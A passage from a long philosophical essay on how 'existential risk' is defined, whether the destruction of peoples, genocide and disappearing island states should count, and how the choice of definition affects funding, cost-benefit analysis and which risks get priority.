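The islands still obtained a kind of exception. The same article describes the new position on statehood as flexibility for states facing an existential threat, rather than a new definition that applies to all states. Suspending an old rule for a country whose survival is threatened is close to what the Copenhagen School would predict.

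Its members were wary of such exceptions because declaring an emergency tends to shut down argument, and they generally preferred ordinary politics. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry give a similar warning about emergency powers and existential risk. The security clause in the Falepili treaty gives some support to this worry, because a government that says its country may cease to exist is in a poor position to bargain.

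### What the islands have gained

Island states have had the most success with requests that demand little of other countries, such as letting Tuvalu keep its UN seat and its fishing grounds. They have had less success in getting money and emissions cuts. Before the 2015 Paris Agreement, they campaigned under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive" and got a limit of 1.5°C into the text as a goal. That was probably the greatest success of any argument from survival in climate diplomacy. But in 2026 a UN report concluded that the world can no longer hold to the limit, and Anderson puts the warming expected under current policies at about 2.6°C.

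It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the word itself. *Concluding the Normative Synergy on State Continuity* gives much of the credit for the legal gains to patient work through the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts, whose reports forced other governments to take a position. Using the word may have helped bring those governments to the meetings, but the drafting still had to be done.

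Calling an inhabited country doomed can also harm its people, in some of the same ways as declaring a living people extinct. Donors may hesitate to build a hospital on an island they expect to disappear, and young people may see little reason to stay. Pacific campaigners have answered this description with the slogan "We are not drowning, we are fighting". In Kiribati, President Taneti Maamau, elected in 2016, dropped his predecessor's emphasis on preparing people to emigrate and promised to develop the islands instead.

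### Would a restrictive definition cost them anything?

For now, it would do island states little harm if researchers' definitions of existential risk excluded their losses. Researchers use Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, but diplomats don't have to. Teo can be right that sea-level rise is an existential risk to Tuvalu even if a researcher is right that it isn't one to humanity.

The two usages sometimes come into contact. The United States has written the extinction-only definition into law, and governments referred to "catastrophic and existential risks" in the UN's 2024 Pact for the Future without defining either term. If UN officials adopted a definition that required a threat to all of humanity, the islands would lose their strongest word in the one place where they have much influence. They could probably prevent this, since small island states hold nearly a fifth of the votes in the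 General Assembly.

A greater danger is that someone might use the restrictive definition to decide how much warming is acceptable. The difference between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming probably changes the chance of human extinction very little, but it could determine whether people can keep living on an atoll. An official who considered only humanity's potential would have almost no reason to prefer 1.5°C. Few existential risk researchers would recommend setting climate policy that way, because they accept that other harms matter too.

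The islanders' best argument is that they contributed almost nothing to the emissions raising the sea, while other countries contributed a great deal. That gives them a claim to help and to emissions cuts, whatever their loss is called. The claim would hold even if every Tuvaluan could move safely to Queensland and keep the language.

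## Proposals to narrow, widen or divide the definition

Researchers who want to estimate existential risk have to define "existential", though diplomats can use the word without doing so. Some researchers would narrow the term to human extinction. Others would state more exactly how much of the future a catastrophe must destroy to count, or would split the term into several. Supporters of an inclusive definition have mostly argued for one without writing it out.

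### Extinction only

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that people on both sides of the AI debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They acknowledge that philosophers such as Ord also count a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes. But because the debate about AI is mostly about extinction, they propose that existential risk be "primarily understood as the risk of humanity's extinction".

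Limiting the term to extinction is a reasonable choice for one paper, but it is weaker as a general proposal. A permanent world tyranny is no less serious because people talk mostly about extinction, and anyone who means extinction can say "extinction risk". The narrow usage would at least prevent one common mistake. Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, and Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain in *Democratising Risk* that journalists keep reporting this as the chance of extinction.

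Extinction is also harder to define than it looks. Greaves points out that an Earth without people would not be a catastrophe if they had moved to other planets and were flourishing there, but that our extinction would be just as much of a catastrophe even if unrelated aliens were flourishing elsewhere. Her best version of the extinction-only definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

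Torres showed in 2015 that a definition can count too much or too little as a catastrophe. Under a definition that refers only to *Homo sapiens*, it would be a catastrophe if our descendants evolved into a wiser and kinder species. But if someone copied a religious extremist's mind into a computer, and its digital descendants killed every human being and built a brilliant civilisation across the stars, Earth-originating intelligent life would have survived and done very well. On a literal reading of Bostrom's wording, this would not be an existential catastrophe, although Bostrom plainly thinks it would be and wrote a book about how to prevent such a takeover. Torres tentatively suggested defining the victims as "our current population or any future population that we care about".

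The difficulty is deciding who counts as "we". Greaves says that replacement by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the successors have the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. Torres thinks replacement would be a catastrophe if we don't want the successors to destroy our lineage, however superior they are. The same disagreement arose over whether, under Konrad Meyer's plan for eastern Europe, settlers who live well can make up for the people they replace. Anyone who agrees with Torres about machine successors already accepts much of the inclusive side's argument about peoples.

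### Greaves on lost value

Greaves wants a definition that also covers outcomes about as bad as premature extinction, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level forever. She assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some people deny this and would need another benchmark. They may give little weight to people who would never be born, care far more about suffering than happiness, or think other animals would be better off without humans.

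Under the simplest proposed definition, an existential catastrophe is any event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by what would be lost if humanity died out immediately but painlessly. This definition would include her example of helping someone across the road, if a world tyranny happened to follow. One could avoid this by counting only the harm within the event itself, as people do when they call the tsunami of December 2004 a catastrophe because of those it drowned. Greaves rejects this solution because most of the loss in an existential catastrophe comes afterwards. Under a definition that includes those later losses, the deaths themselves count for little, since a violent extinction would be only slightly worse than a painless one.

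Greaves therefore prefers expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 and immediate extinction has a value of zero. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it removes more than some large share of the 100. She suggests the share might be 90 per cent, though 50 would also be reasonable. If a German victory in the Second World War had brought a one per cent chance of a lasting world tyranny, and such a tyranny was worth no more than extinction, the victory would have removed about one point. It would have raised existential risk considerably without being an existential catastrophe.

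Greaves calculates the loss by asking what the event would bring about, holding fixed what had already happened, a procedure that decision theorists call counterfactual imaging. The more obvious method is to suppose that one learns of the event and then work out the expected value again. By that method, if the subjects of her secretly permanent dictatorship found out the truth, the discovery would itself be an existential catastrophe, because their expectations would fall enormously. Similarly, when the Allied governments publicly declared in December 1942 that Germany was exterminating the Jews, the declaration was terrible news but was not itself part of the catastrophe.

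The definition is also difficult to apply to past events. Because the Holocaust is well known, any estimate of humanity's prospects today already takes it into account, and supposing that it happened does not change the estimate. Applied carelessly, the definition would therefore imply that no well-known event was ever an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging a past event by the evidence available before it happened.

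Bostrom and Ord write about "potential" rather than expected value. If potential means the best future that is still possible, a world dictatorship with a one per cent chance of being overthrown has destroyed none of it, though expected value would fall by about 99 per cent. Ord has also considered measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves objects that many of the disasters in question are disasters because humanity will not act well, and this measure assumes that it will. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, is just expected value, and that it would be clearer to say so.

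Her conclusion weakens the argument that losing cultures destroys potential because it leaves a narrower range of good futures. If only the average matters, a narrower range is bad only when it lowers the average. But she adds in a footnote that a large enough loss of value other than welfare could count in principle. Someone who thinks languages are valuable in themselves could therefore accept her definition but reach different conclusions.

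Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. She adds this condition because of an imaginary case in which a sadist creates more people this century than we expect to live after 2200, and tortures all of them. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal. The loss of value could equal that from extinction, but Greaves is inclined to exclude the case because it is unrealistic and would distract from the dangers people actually face. So by her definition, an event could be as bad as human extinction without being existential. This supports both the restrictive side's claim that the classification doesn't measure how bad an event is and the critics' claim that the boundary partly reflects what researchers want to pay attention to.

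Schuster and Woods complain in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* that nobody in the field discusses what "existential" means, but Greaves does so in a footnote. She has some sympathy with the objection that many of the cases she wants to cover are not obviously about the existence of anything, and she thinks the broader concept would ideally have another name. One could reply that these cases concern the existence of a flourishing future. Greaves keeps the word for continuity with earlier work, a practical reason that makes it harder to argue that the inclusive side is using the word wrongly.

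### Splitting the subject into four

Cremer and Kemp would rather stop defining existential risk by lost value. They have five objections to doing so, mostly aimed at Ord.

They say Ord's definition is neutral in its wording but not in practice. Ord dwells on settling space in the last chapter of *The Precipice*, and he counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe without explaining why people who value freedom or equality should agree. They also think he is wrong to want humanity to make itself safe before a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is, because nobody can tell whether that potential is safe without knowing what it is.

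They also argue that people cannot reduce the risks without choosing between conflicting values. Some people think slowing down technology would make us safer, but transhumanists would see it as a catastrophe. Even Covid-19, a much smaller crisis, brought different ideas of a good society into conflict. Abstract wording hides these choices, whereas Bostrom's open commitment to transhumanism at least told readers what they might want to reject. Finally, they complain that the definitions are too vague for researchers to apply consistently, because the definitions don't specify how much value must be lost or how likely the loss must be to last.

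People can agree that an asteroid strike would be terrible without agreeing about what makes a good future, which weakens the objection about order. Cremer and Kemp admit this, but they think there is little agreement beyond such cases. The objection about vagueness is harder to answer, because even Greaves's threshold could fall anywhere between 50 and 90 per cent.

 

They propose four separate subjects instead:

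- *Extinction risk* is the study of what could cause human extinction, and how likely it is.
- *Catastrophic risk* is the same kind of study for global catastrophes.
- *Extinction ethics* asks how good or bad human extinction would be.
- *Existential ethics* asks which forms of society are good or bad, now as well as in the far future.

Scientists could then work on the two kinds of risk without first agreeing about utopia. Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition helps much when people have different values. They may agree on which events count but disagree about how bad those events are, or agree on how bad the events are but disagree about which ones count, and she sees no clear advantage in either. But a scientist who only wants to estimate how many people a nuclear winter would kill is surely better off not having to settle questions about utopia.

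Genocide fits poorly into the scheme. Existential ethics could explain why the murder of a small people is bad, but neither of the two scientific subjects would study how it happens, because such a genocide falls far below the usual thresholds for a global catastrophe. Genocide scholars already study this, so the gap matters only if people assume the four subjects cover everything worth preventing.

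In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki divide existential catastrophes by outcome into extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment means that people lose any real influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of regaining it, even if they remain numerous and prosperous. This definition, if applied to a single people, would come close to describing what Kyle Whyte says happened to the Anishinaabe, although he doesn't call their loss permanent.

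### Catastrophes without a decisive moment

Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that add up to something bad. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative one, on which many smaller disruptions weaken society until another shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. In her main example, set in 2040, AI has spread propaganda, broken into household devices, extended surveillance and eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, none of which would end civilisation alone.

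Kasirzadeh changes only how an existential catastrophe can come about. The outcome must still be extinction or an unrecoverable decline, so her proposal doesn't make any single genocide existential. But it helps those who think that losing enough cultures would destroy most of humanity's potential, because such a gradual loss might not count under Ord's wording.

The main objection is that she sets no threshold and leaves that to other work. Suppose, unrealistically, that each of 7,000 languages carried an equal share of humanity's potential. The loss of the 3,501st would cross a 50 per cent threshold, although it would be no worse than the loss before it. This makes it hard to say when the catastrophe happened, but it matters much less for prevention, since anyone who wants to stay below the threshold has a reason to save each language.

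### What an inclusive definition would need

Ageing is hard to place in Bostrom's 2002 grid because it is global and terminal, killing everyone everywhere, yet humanity carries on. Torres's revised grid, written for IEET, separates how far a harm spreads from how many generations it affects. It classifies ageing as global, terminal and limited to each generation, and the destruction of a people as local, terminal and transgenerational.

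Torres also gave "terminal" its dictionary meaning, so that a group has either ended or not. This is simpler, but it would classify everything that surviving peoples have suffered as "endurable", the same category as a recession. An inclusive definition needs a category between "terminal" and "endurable".

A definition that covers the destruction of groups also has to say which groups count. One option is the Genocide Convention's list of protected groups. *Rethinking the Protected Object of Genocide* (Minakov, 2026) argues that the law should instead protect a "form of life", meaning an inherited way of living together that includes such things as language, kinship, religion and ties to land. This excludes professions and political parties, but it could still include every village. It would help to add the condition that nobody else lives in much the same way. If a flood destroyed one village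 in Normandy, its neighbours would still speak the same language and farm in the same way, but if it destroyed a valley in New Guinea with its own language, nobody would be left to carry on that language and way of farming.

How complete must the destruction be? Judges have faced a similar question, because genocide includes the intent to destroy a group "in part". In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that the part must be "significant enough to have an impact on the group as a whole". According to *Substantial part of targeted group*, IRMCT's digest of the tribunals' case law, judges start with the size of the part, both in absolute numbers and relative to the whole group, and may also consider how prominent it is. Krstić's lawyers had argued that there were too few victims at Srebrenica, where about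 40,000 Muslims lived, roughly one in fifty of those in Bosnia. The judges replied that the community's importance was "not captured solely by its size", according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR).

This rule concerns what the killers intended, so it can't serve unchanged as a definition of catastrophe. Minakov's test for genocide comes closer. It requires an attack on a form of life, an intent to end it, and a scale large enough to threaten its continuation. An inclusive definition of catastrophe would drop the intent, since a disease can end a people too, and would require that the form of life actually end. But the intent requirement excludes languages that fade over generations and people who assimilate for economic reasons. Without it, the definition needs another way to exclude changes that people freely choose. One possible wording is an event, or a connected series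 of events, that permanently ends a people's shared way of life, against its members' will and without heirs who carry it on.

Groups can also contain smaller groups. The destruction of Jewish Vilna was part of the destruction of Yiddish-speaking Eastern Europe, so counting both would count the same deaths twice. The simplest solution would be to count only the largest group that was destroyed.

If a sect of 200 people has its own inherited way of life, it is hard to find a principled reason to exclude its destruction from the definition, and a minimum size would also exclude many Indigenous peoples. But it would be absurd to treat that loss as equal to the destruction of a nation of millions. A government that could save either two such sects or one nation of ten million should not choose the sects because there are more of them. The two kinds of loss probably belong to the same category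 but differ in severity, just as killing one person and killing a hundred are both murder. This brings back the counting of lives that many critics distrust, though the loss of the culture would still count separately.

### Would a wider term stop guiding attention?

If the loss of any single language counted as an existential catastrophe, one would occur about every three weeks until 2100, on Bromham and colleagues' projection. Nobody could treat each one as an emergency, so the term would soon lose most of its use as a warning. Some delegates had the same worry about cultural genocide in 1948. Minakov notes that many of them represented governments that were themselves suppressing cultures, which is a reason to suspect their motives but doesn't refute their argument.

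Those who favor an inclusive definition can reply that the restrictive one already covers very different outcomes. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition includes both a nuclear war that kills everyone soon and a billion years in which people live sustainably and equitably without major new technology. If the term can cover both, it seems odd to say that adding the Holocaust would make it meaningless.

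This reply shows that the restrictive term is less clear than its defenders suggest, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A term can cover very different events and still guide attention if those events are rare. The restrictive definition covers no past events, while an inclusive one would cover many. The wording suggested above would reduce that number, because many peoples continue after losing a language, but it would probably still include hundreds of cases since 1492.

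A narrow definition doesn't prevent misuse either. The legal definition of genocide is strict, yet Russia still claimed there was a genocide in Donbas to justify invading Ukraine in 2022. Minakov thinks a better definition would reduce such abuse, but this seems optimistic because propagandists rarely follow definitions.

The dilution objection is strong against calling every loss of a people an "existential catastrophe" without saying for whom, but it has little force against the relative usage, as in "an existential catastrophe for the Beothuk", because the listener learns at once how far the loss extended.

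### Four definitions applied to the cases

The table judges events by what has happened or is happening now, not by how likely something worse once was. The mortality threshold is a tenth of the world's population, and the last column uses the wording suggested above for an inclusive definition. That wording would not necessarily cover a permanent world tyranny, because a tyrant might let every people keep its language and customs, so an inclusive definition would have to supplement the standard one rather than replace it.

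| Case | Extinction only | Lost potential | A tenth of humanity dies | Destruction of a people or culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Holocaust | No | No. Most good futures stayed open, though Lemkin would say that nobody can replace what was lost | No. It killed about a quarter of one per cent of humanity | Yes for Yiddish-speaking Eastern Europe. The Jewish people survived |
| Nazi war on the Slavic peoples | No | No. A German victory might have led to a lasting tyranny, but Germany lost | No. Even the whole war killed only about 3 per cent | No. The peoples survived, though the German plans would have destroyed several |
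| Colonial destruction in the Americas | No | Probably not. The case is strongest for those who value separate civilisations | Disputed. The fall was about a tenth of humanity, but over a century and on uncertain figures | Yes for peoples such as the Beothuk. Disputed for those who survived the end of their societies |
| The Crow | No | No. One way of life is a small part of the whole range | No | Disputed. The hunting life ended, but the Crow and their language continue |
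| The Black Death | No | No. Europe recovered | Disputed. Estimates run from 5 to 15 per cent, partly because nobody knows what happened in China | No for Europe's larger peoples. Disputed for the Jewish communities that townspeople destroyed |
| Island states | No | No | No | Not yet. It could become one if the islanders scatter and their grandchildren lose the language |
| Permanent world tyranny | No | Yes, if most later lives are bad | Only if it kills that many | Disputed. It depends on whether the regime suppresses peoples as well as persons |

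## How the definition affects which risks come first

Under Bostrom and Ord's definition, only one row of that table, a permanent world tyranny, is clearly an existential catastrophe. How much this matters in practice depends on how much priority people give existential risks over everything else, and Bostrom has argued for giving them far more.

### Bostrom's rule and his arithmetic

Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, which he defines as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In 2002 he offered it as a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral aims. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes a stronger statement of his, that for utilitarians who want the greatest total happiness, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

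Bostrom's main argument is about the number of future people. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) starts with a cautious estimate that if the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives (ten million billion). Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 100 million lives on average.

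Bostrom's larger estimate is 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of a century each, lived mostly by minds running on computers in space. He gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would therefore be worth 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom says it would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10²⁰ lives, so he understates his own result by a factor of ten billion. A reader pointed out this error in a forum post, *help me understand this expected value calculation*.

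The correction strengthens Bostrom's conclusion, but it also shows how little that conclusion depends on evidence, since very few conclusions would stay the same after an error of a factor of ten billion in either direction. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are inflated. One problem is that averting a single danger does not secure the next billion years, because humanity also has to survive all the later ones. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, Ord's estimate for this century, humanity could expect about five more centuries, because 5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ and so on add up to five. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries.

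Bostrom's argument therefore requires existential risk to fall almost to zero fairly soon and stay there, as Ord hopes it will. People who expect the risk to remain high should, counterintuitively, see less value in reducing it now, because they expect a shorter future even if that reduction succeeds.

### Two invented projects

Suppose a donor can fund one of two projects that cost the same. Project A would lower the chance of a genocide that kills 5 million people from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Project B would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. The table shows how many lives each would save on average.

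| Whose lives count | Project A (genocide) | Project B (extinction) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 330 million citizens of a distant country | 0 | 33 |
| Everyone alive, about 8 billion people | 5,000 | 800 |
| Everyone alive and 10¹⁶ future people | 5,000 | 1 billion |
| The same, if the genocide would raise the risk of extinction by one in ten million | 1,005,000 | 1 billion |
| The same, if it would raise the risk by one in ten thousand | 1 billion | 1 billion |

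The ranking changes twice as the donor's concern widens. B comes first for someone who cares only about the distant country, A for someone who cares about everybody alive, and B again for someone who also counts future people. The donor gets these answers without using the word "existential", because calling the genocide an existential catastrophe would not change the number of lives in A's total.

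The size of the future matters as much as whether future lives are counted. If humanity could expect only five more centuries, with about ten billion births in each, B would save roughly 5,800 lives, only slightly more than A would.

The third row also relies on an unstated assumption that favours B. For B, the table counts everyone who would ever live, but for A it counts only the victims and none of their descendants. This is fair only if other people have enough extra children that the world's population ends up the same. Five million people are one in 1,600 of those alive. If humanity stayed smaller by that proportion for ever, the genocide would prevent about six trillion future lives, and A would save more than six billion, far more than B would.

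In the long run, population probably depends mostly on food, space and how many children people want, so later births would make up most of the population lost to a genocide. But anyone who relies on this assumes that one people's descendants can replace another's.

More generally, A matches B if the genocide would reduce the value of humanity's future by one ten-thousandth. It could do this by making extinction more likely or by leaving fewer people, a poorer culture, or worse values. Nobody knows how large these effects would be, and most effects of any event probably fade over a million years. But a ten-thousandth is a small fraction, so a donor who cares about the far future can't dismiss A just because the genocide would not be existential.

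### Losses that fall short

Under maxipok, people should ignore losses of this kind. Forethought, a research group that shares Bostrom's concern for the far future, thinks this is a mistake. In its example, engineered diseases give small terrorist groups a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A world government would eliminate this danger, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, lowering the value of the future by 5 per cent.

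If the future without a world government is worth 100, the danger of terrorism reduces its expected value to 99. With a world government, the expected value is 95. Maxipok still favours the world government because its only criterion is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, which rises from 99 to 100 per cent.

Bostrom defends the concept of existential risk by arguing that likely futures are either very good or very bad, with few in between. If most civilisations that start out well eventually reach something close to the best possible future, only catastrophe matters much. He accepts that the concept is less useful if there is a wide range of futures of middling value. Forethought thinks such a range probably exists. For example, a dictator who could never lose power might build anything from a horrific society to a wonderful one. Powerful AI or a permanent world government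 might also lock in people's values and institutions for a very long time, so losses that would once have faded would last.

If Forethought is right, a researcher can keep the restrictive definition and still put some weight on the destruction of cultures, unless they also adopt a rule that nothing outside the definition counts.

### When a mandate uses the label

The label does matter when a fund, an institute or a law covers only existential risks. A donor who counts only people alive today would prefer Project A. If that donor gives to a fund limited to existential risks, the money can go to B but not to A, and on average 4,200 more people will die than if it had gone to A.

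America's Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 limits existential risk to extinction, but the assessment it orders covers the wider category of global catastrophic risk. The law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. It lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden changes in climate and emerging technologies as examples of threats. Since these are only examples, officials could add a genocide if they thought it large enough to set back civilisation across the world.

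RAND, an American research organisation, produced the assessment for the government. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers only the hazards on the list, with AI as the emerging technology. It says that warming of 2°C is likely and would be catastrophic "on a local to regional scale but not globally". The loss of a country like Tuvalu would therefore fall below the threshold.

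Congress had already addressed genocide in the Elie Wiesel Genocide and Atrocities Prevention Act of 2018, under which American diplomats learn to recognise the warning signs. Leaving genocide out of the catastrophe law does little harm if other officials have the staff to work on it. In 2025, however, the State Department closed the bureau that had coordinated much of this work, as part of a wider reorganisation unrelated to definitions of existential risk.

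Private funders differ in what they support. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risks. It chooses causes by asking how much harm a problem does, how neglected it is, and how much good more money would do. Its programmes include AI, biosecurity, global health and farm animals. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker within effective altruism, mostly supports work on AI and pandemics. A proposal to prevent a genocide would fit badly into any of these programmes, and the applicant would probably have to argue that the work also reduced one of the risks they cover.

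A group can reasonably specialise, as a cancer charity does when it leaves heart disease to other charities. Specialising becomes a problem if people treat the group's list of priorities as a ranking of everything that matters, or if no one else has money for what the list leaves out.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They think Bostrom's kind of argument is a poor basis for public policy because many voters reject its premise and because it would justify cutting pensions, medical care and parks to reduce existential risk by a tiny amount.

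They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for this century, they put the chance of one at 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. Together these give about 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent in the next decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

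Shulman and Thornley list measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. These include better protective equipment and vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, arms control, and research on AI safety. They assume that the whole package would lower the risk by at least a tenth of a percentage point, and work out its value to Americans as follows:

- Each American's chance of dying falls by 0.055 percentage points, because at least five people in nine would die in a catastrophe.
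- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- American regulators value a life by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting this at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

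About four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. The benefits are more than twenty times the cost with the values Shulman and Thornley think are more realistic.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the package would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. They defend it by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This is only a judgement, though it sounds modest.

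They also use Ord's figure for existential catastrophes caused by AI as the chance that AI kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's definition is too broad for this calculation because it includes catastrophes that kill no one. If only half of those AI catastrophes involved at least 5 billion deaths, the risk over the century would fall from 17 per cent to about 12.5 per cent, though their conclusion would probably still hold.

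Cost-benefit analysis can also change which risks come first. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at only 0.1 per cent. A government that wanted to save its own citizens would therefore spend more on preventing nuclear war than one that cared only about existential risk. Shulman and Thornley think the difference in total existential risk would be small, because the best measures against AI and pandemic disasters are worth paying for on either view.

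Genocide ranks much lower under this method because American agencies mostly count benefits to Americans, who would gain nothing directly from Project A if the victims lived abroad. If regulators valued the victims as highly as Americans, the 5,000 lives saved by Project A would be worth $35 billion, compared with $231 million for the 33 Americans saved by Project B. How a national government ranks a foreign genocide therefore depends heavily on whether it counts benefits to foreigners.

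Shulman and Thornley's partial answer is to include in cost-benefit analysis what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. They note that the US Justice Department has used such an estimate to support rules against rape in prisons. If each American would pay $5 a year to prevent genocide abroad, that would justify spending $1.65 billion annually.

An American court struck down a way of measuring environmental damage because it ignored what people would pay just to know that a wilderness exists. Someone could argue for also counting what people would pay to know that a language, or Tuvalu, still exists. But a people's protection should not depend on how much richer strangers care about it.

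### Genocide as a risk factor

Ord has another way to include events like genocide in the ranking, which is to ask how much existential risk would disappear without them. He borrowed this method from public health, where researchers study both diseases and the habits that cause them, and can ask how much illness there would be without smoking. Ord guesses that about a tenth of existential risk would disappear if there were no chance of a war between great powers this century. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, such a war would account for more than one and a half percentage points, far more than asteroids and volcanoes together.

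Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for genocide. Project A would match Project B if the genocide raised the risk of extinction by one in ten thousand. By Ord's figures, a full-scale nuclear war has about a one in fifty chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. If that catastrophe were extinction, the genocide would have to raise the chance of such a war by half a percentage point for the two projects to match. That seems too much for most genocides in small countries far from any nuclear power, but it is not absurd for one that draws in great powers.

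In 1971, Pakistan's army killed hundreds of thousands of people in what is now Bangladesh, in a campaign that many historians call genocide, and about ten million refugees fled to India. India invaded in December. The United States sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal, and the Soviet Union sent warships after it. A few weeks after Pakistan's defeat, its new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, told his scientists to build a nuclear bomb. Pakistan might have wanted one anyway because India was already working on nuclear explosives, but the defeat made the project urgent. The risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which Bostrom uses as an example in his 2002 paper, is partly a result of these killings.

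Cremer and Kemp accept that such links matter but think Ord still separates direct risks from risk factors too sharply. He generally ranks direct risks higher, but they argue that no one understands societies well enough to tell the two apart. Writing about climate change, they call "Is this an existential risk?" a naive question. They would instead ask how much an event adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world at the time, and by what plausible routes.

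Their question is much better for ranking risks because its answers, in the fourth and fifth rows of the table, are numbers instead of yes or no. They also warn that researchers who look for a single hazard that could kill everyone favour speculative new dangers, because nobody has the evidence to rule them out. But it is just as hard to estimate what a genocide adds to the chance of extinction, and people could easily make up a number to suit the cause they already favour.

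Supporters of the inclusive definition will also object to ranking genocide by how much it contributes to other risks. Most of what was wrong with the killings in Bangladesh had nothing to do with Pakistan's bomb. Treating genocide as a risk factor makes sense only if its victims also count for their own sake, as they do in the 5,000 lives that A saves, apart from any effect on extinction risk.

### What prevents genocide and what prevents extinction

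Much of the work on extinction has no bearing on genocide. Finding asteroids requires telescopes, and programmes against engineered diseases need vaccines, safer laboratories and ways to detect outbreaks. Genocide prevention relies on warning of attacks, protection for threatened groups, pressure on leaders, and sometimes armed intervention. None of these measures would stop a supervolcano, and Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to stop one.

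The two kinds of work overlap most in preventing war and restraining rulers. In 2003 the political scientist Barbara Harff studied 126 civil wars and collapses of government between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or mass killing for political reasons. These killings were more likely in countries that were autocracies, that traded little, that had rulers whose ideology excluded some of their people, and that had seen such killings before. Willis and colleagues recommend reducing international tension and the number of nuclear weapons. They also say weak international cooperation and poor human development make several of the catastrophes they consider more likely. A government that helped keep the peace, supported accountable governments and strengthened international institutions would probably reduce the risk of both genocide and these catastrophes.

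Emergency food is also part of both kinds of work. Stockpiles could keep people alive through a nuclear winter, and food convoys can save a population that someone is trying to starve. But a government that wants people to starve will block the convoys, so technical preparation is never enough against genocide.

Stopping genocide sometimes conflicts with reducing existential risk. In 2021 the United States declared that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-west of the country. No government proposed to stop it by force, and one obvious reason is that China has nuclear weapons. Someone who gives strict priority to existential risk would endorse this restraint, and so would most other people.

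Measures to protect humanity can also make genocide easier. Bostrom has discussed surveillance of everyone on Earth as a way to stop terrorists from destroying civilisation. In 1940 the Netherlands had unusually thorough population registers, which helped the Germans find Dutch Jews and murder about three-quarters of them. A state that could watch everyone could find a minority far more quickly.

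### Neglect and emergency powers

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary says longtermists are "shockingly dismissive" of disasters they don't consider existential, even when huge numbers of people may die. Her main example is climate change. She objects to asking whether warming will end humanity or "only" kill billions, because people who think this way will treat the deaths already happening as less urgent. She adds that these deaths fall heavily on Indigenous peoples and other groups with long histories of mistreatment.

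Governments have used definitions to excuse inaction. In the spring of 1994, while Hutu extremists were murdering Rwanda's Tutsis, American officials avoided calling the killings genocide, partly because they feared the word would oblige them to act. But using the word may not help much. In 2004 Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, said genocide was taking place in Darfur and added that this did not require any new action from the United States.

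If the term "genocide" has so little effect even though it is written into an international treaty, calling atrocities "existential" would probably not help their victims much. The danger of neglect is greatest where a fund already uses a definition of "existential" to decide who can apply for money, and widening the fund's rules would be simpler than changing what the word means.

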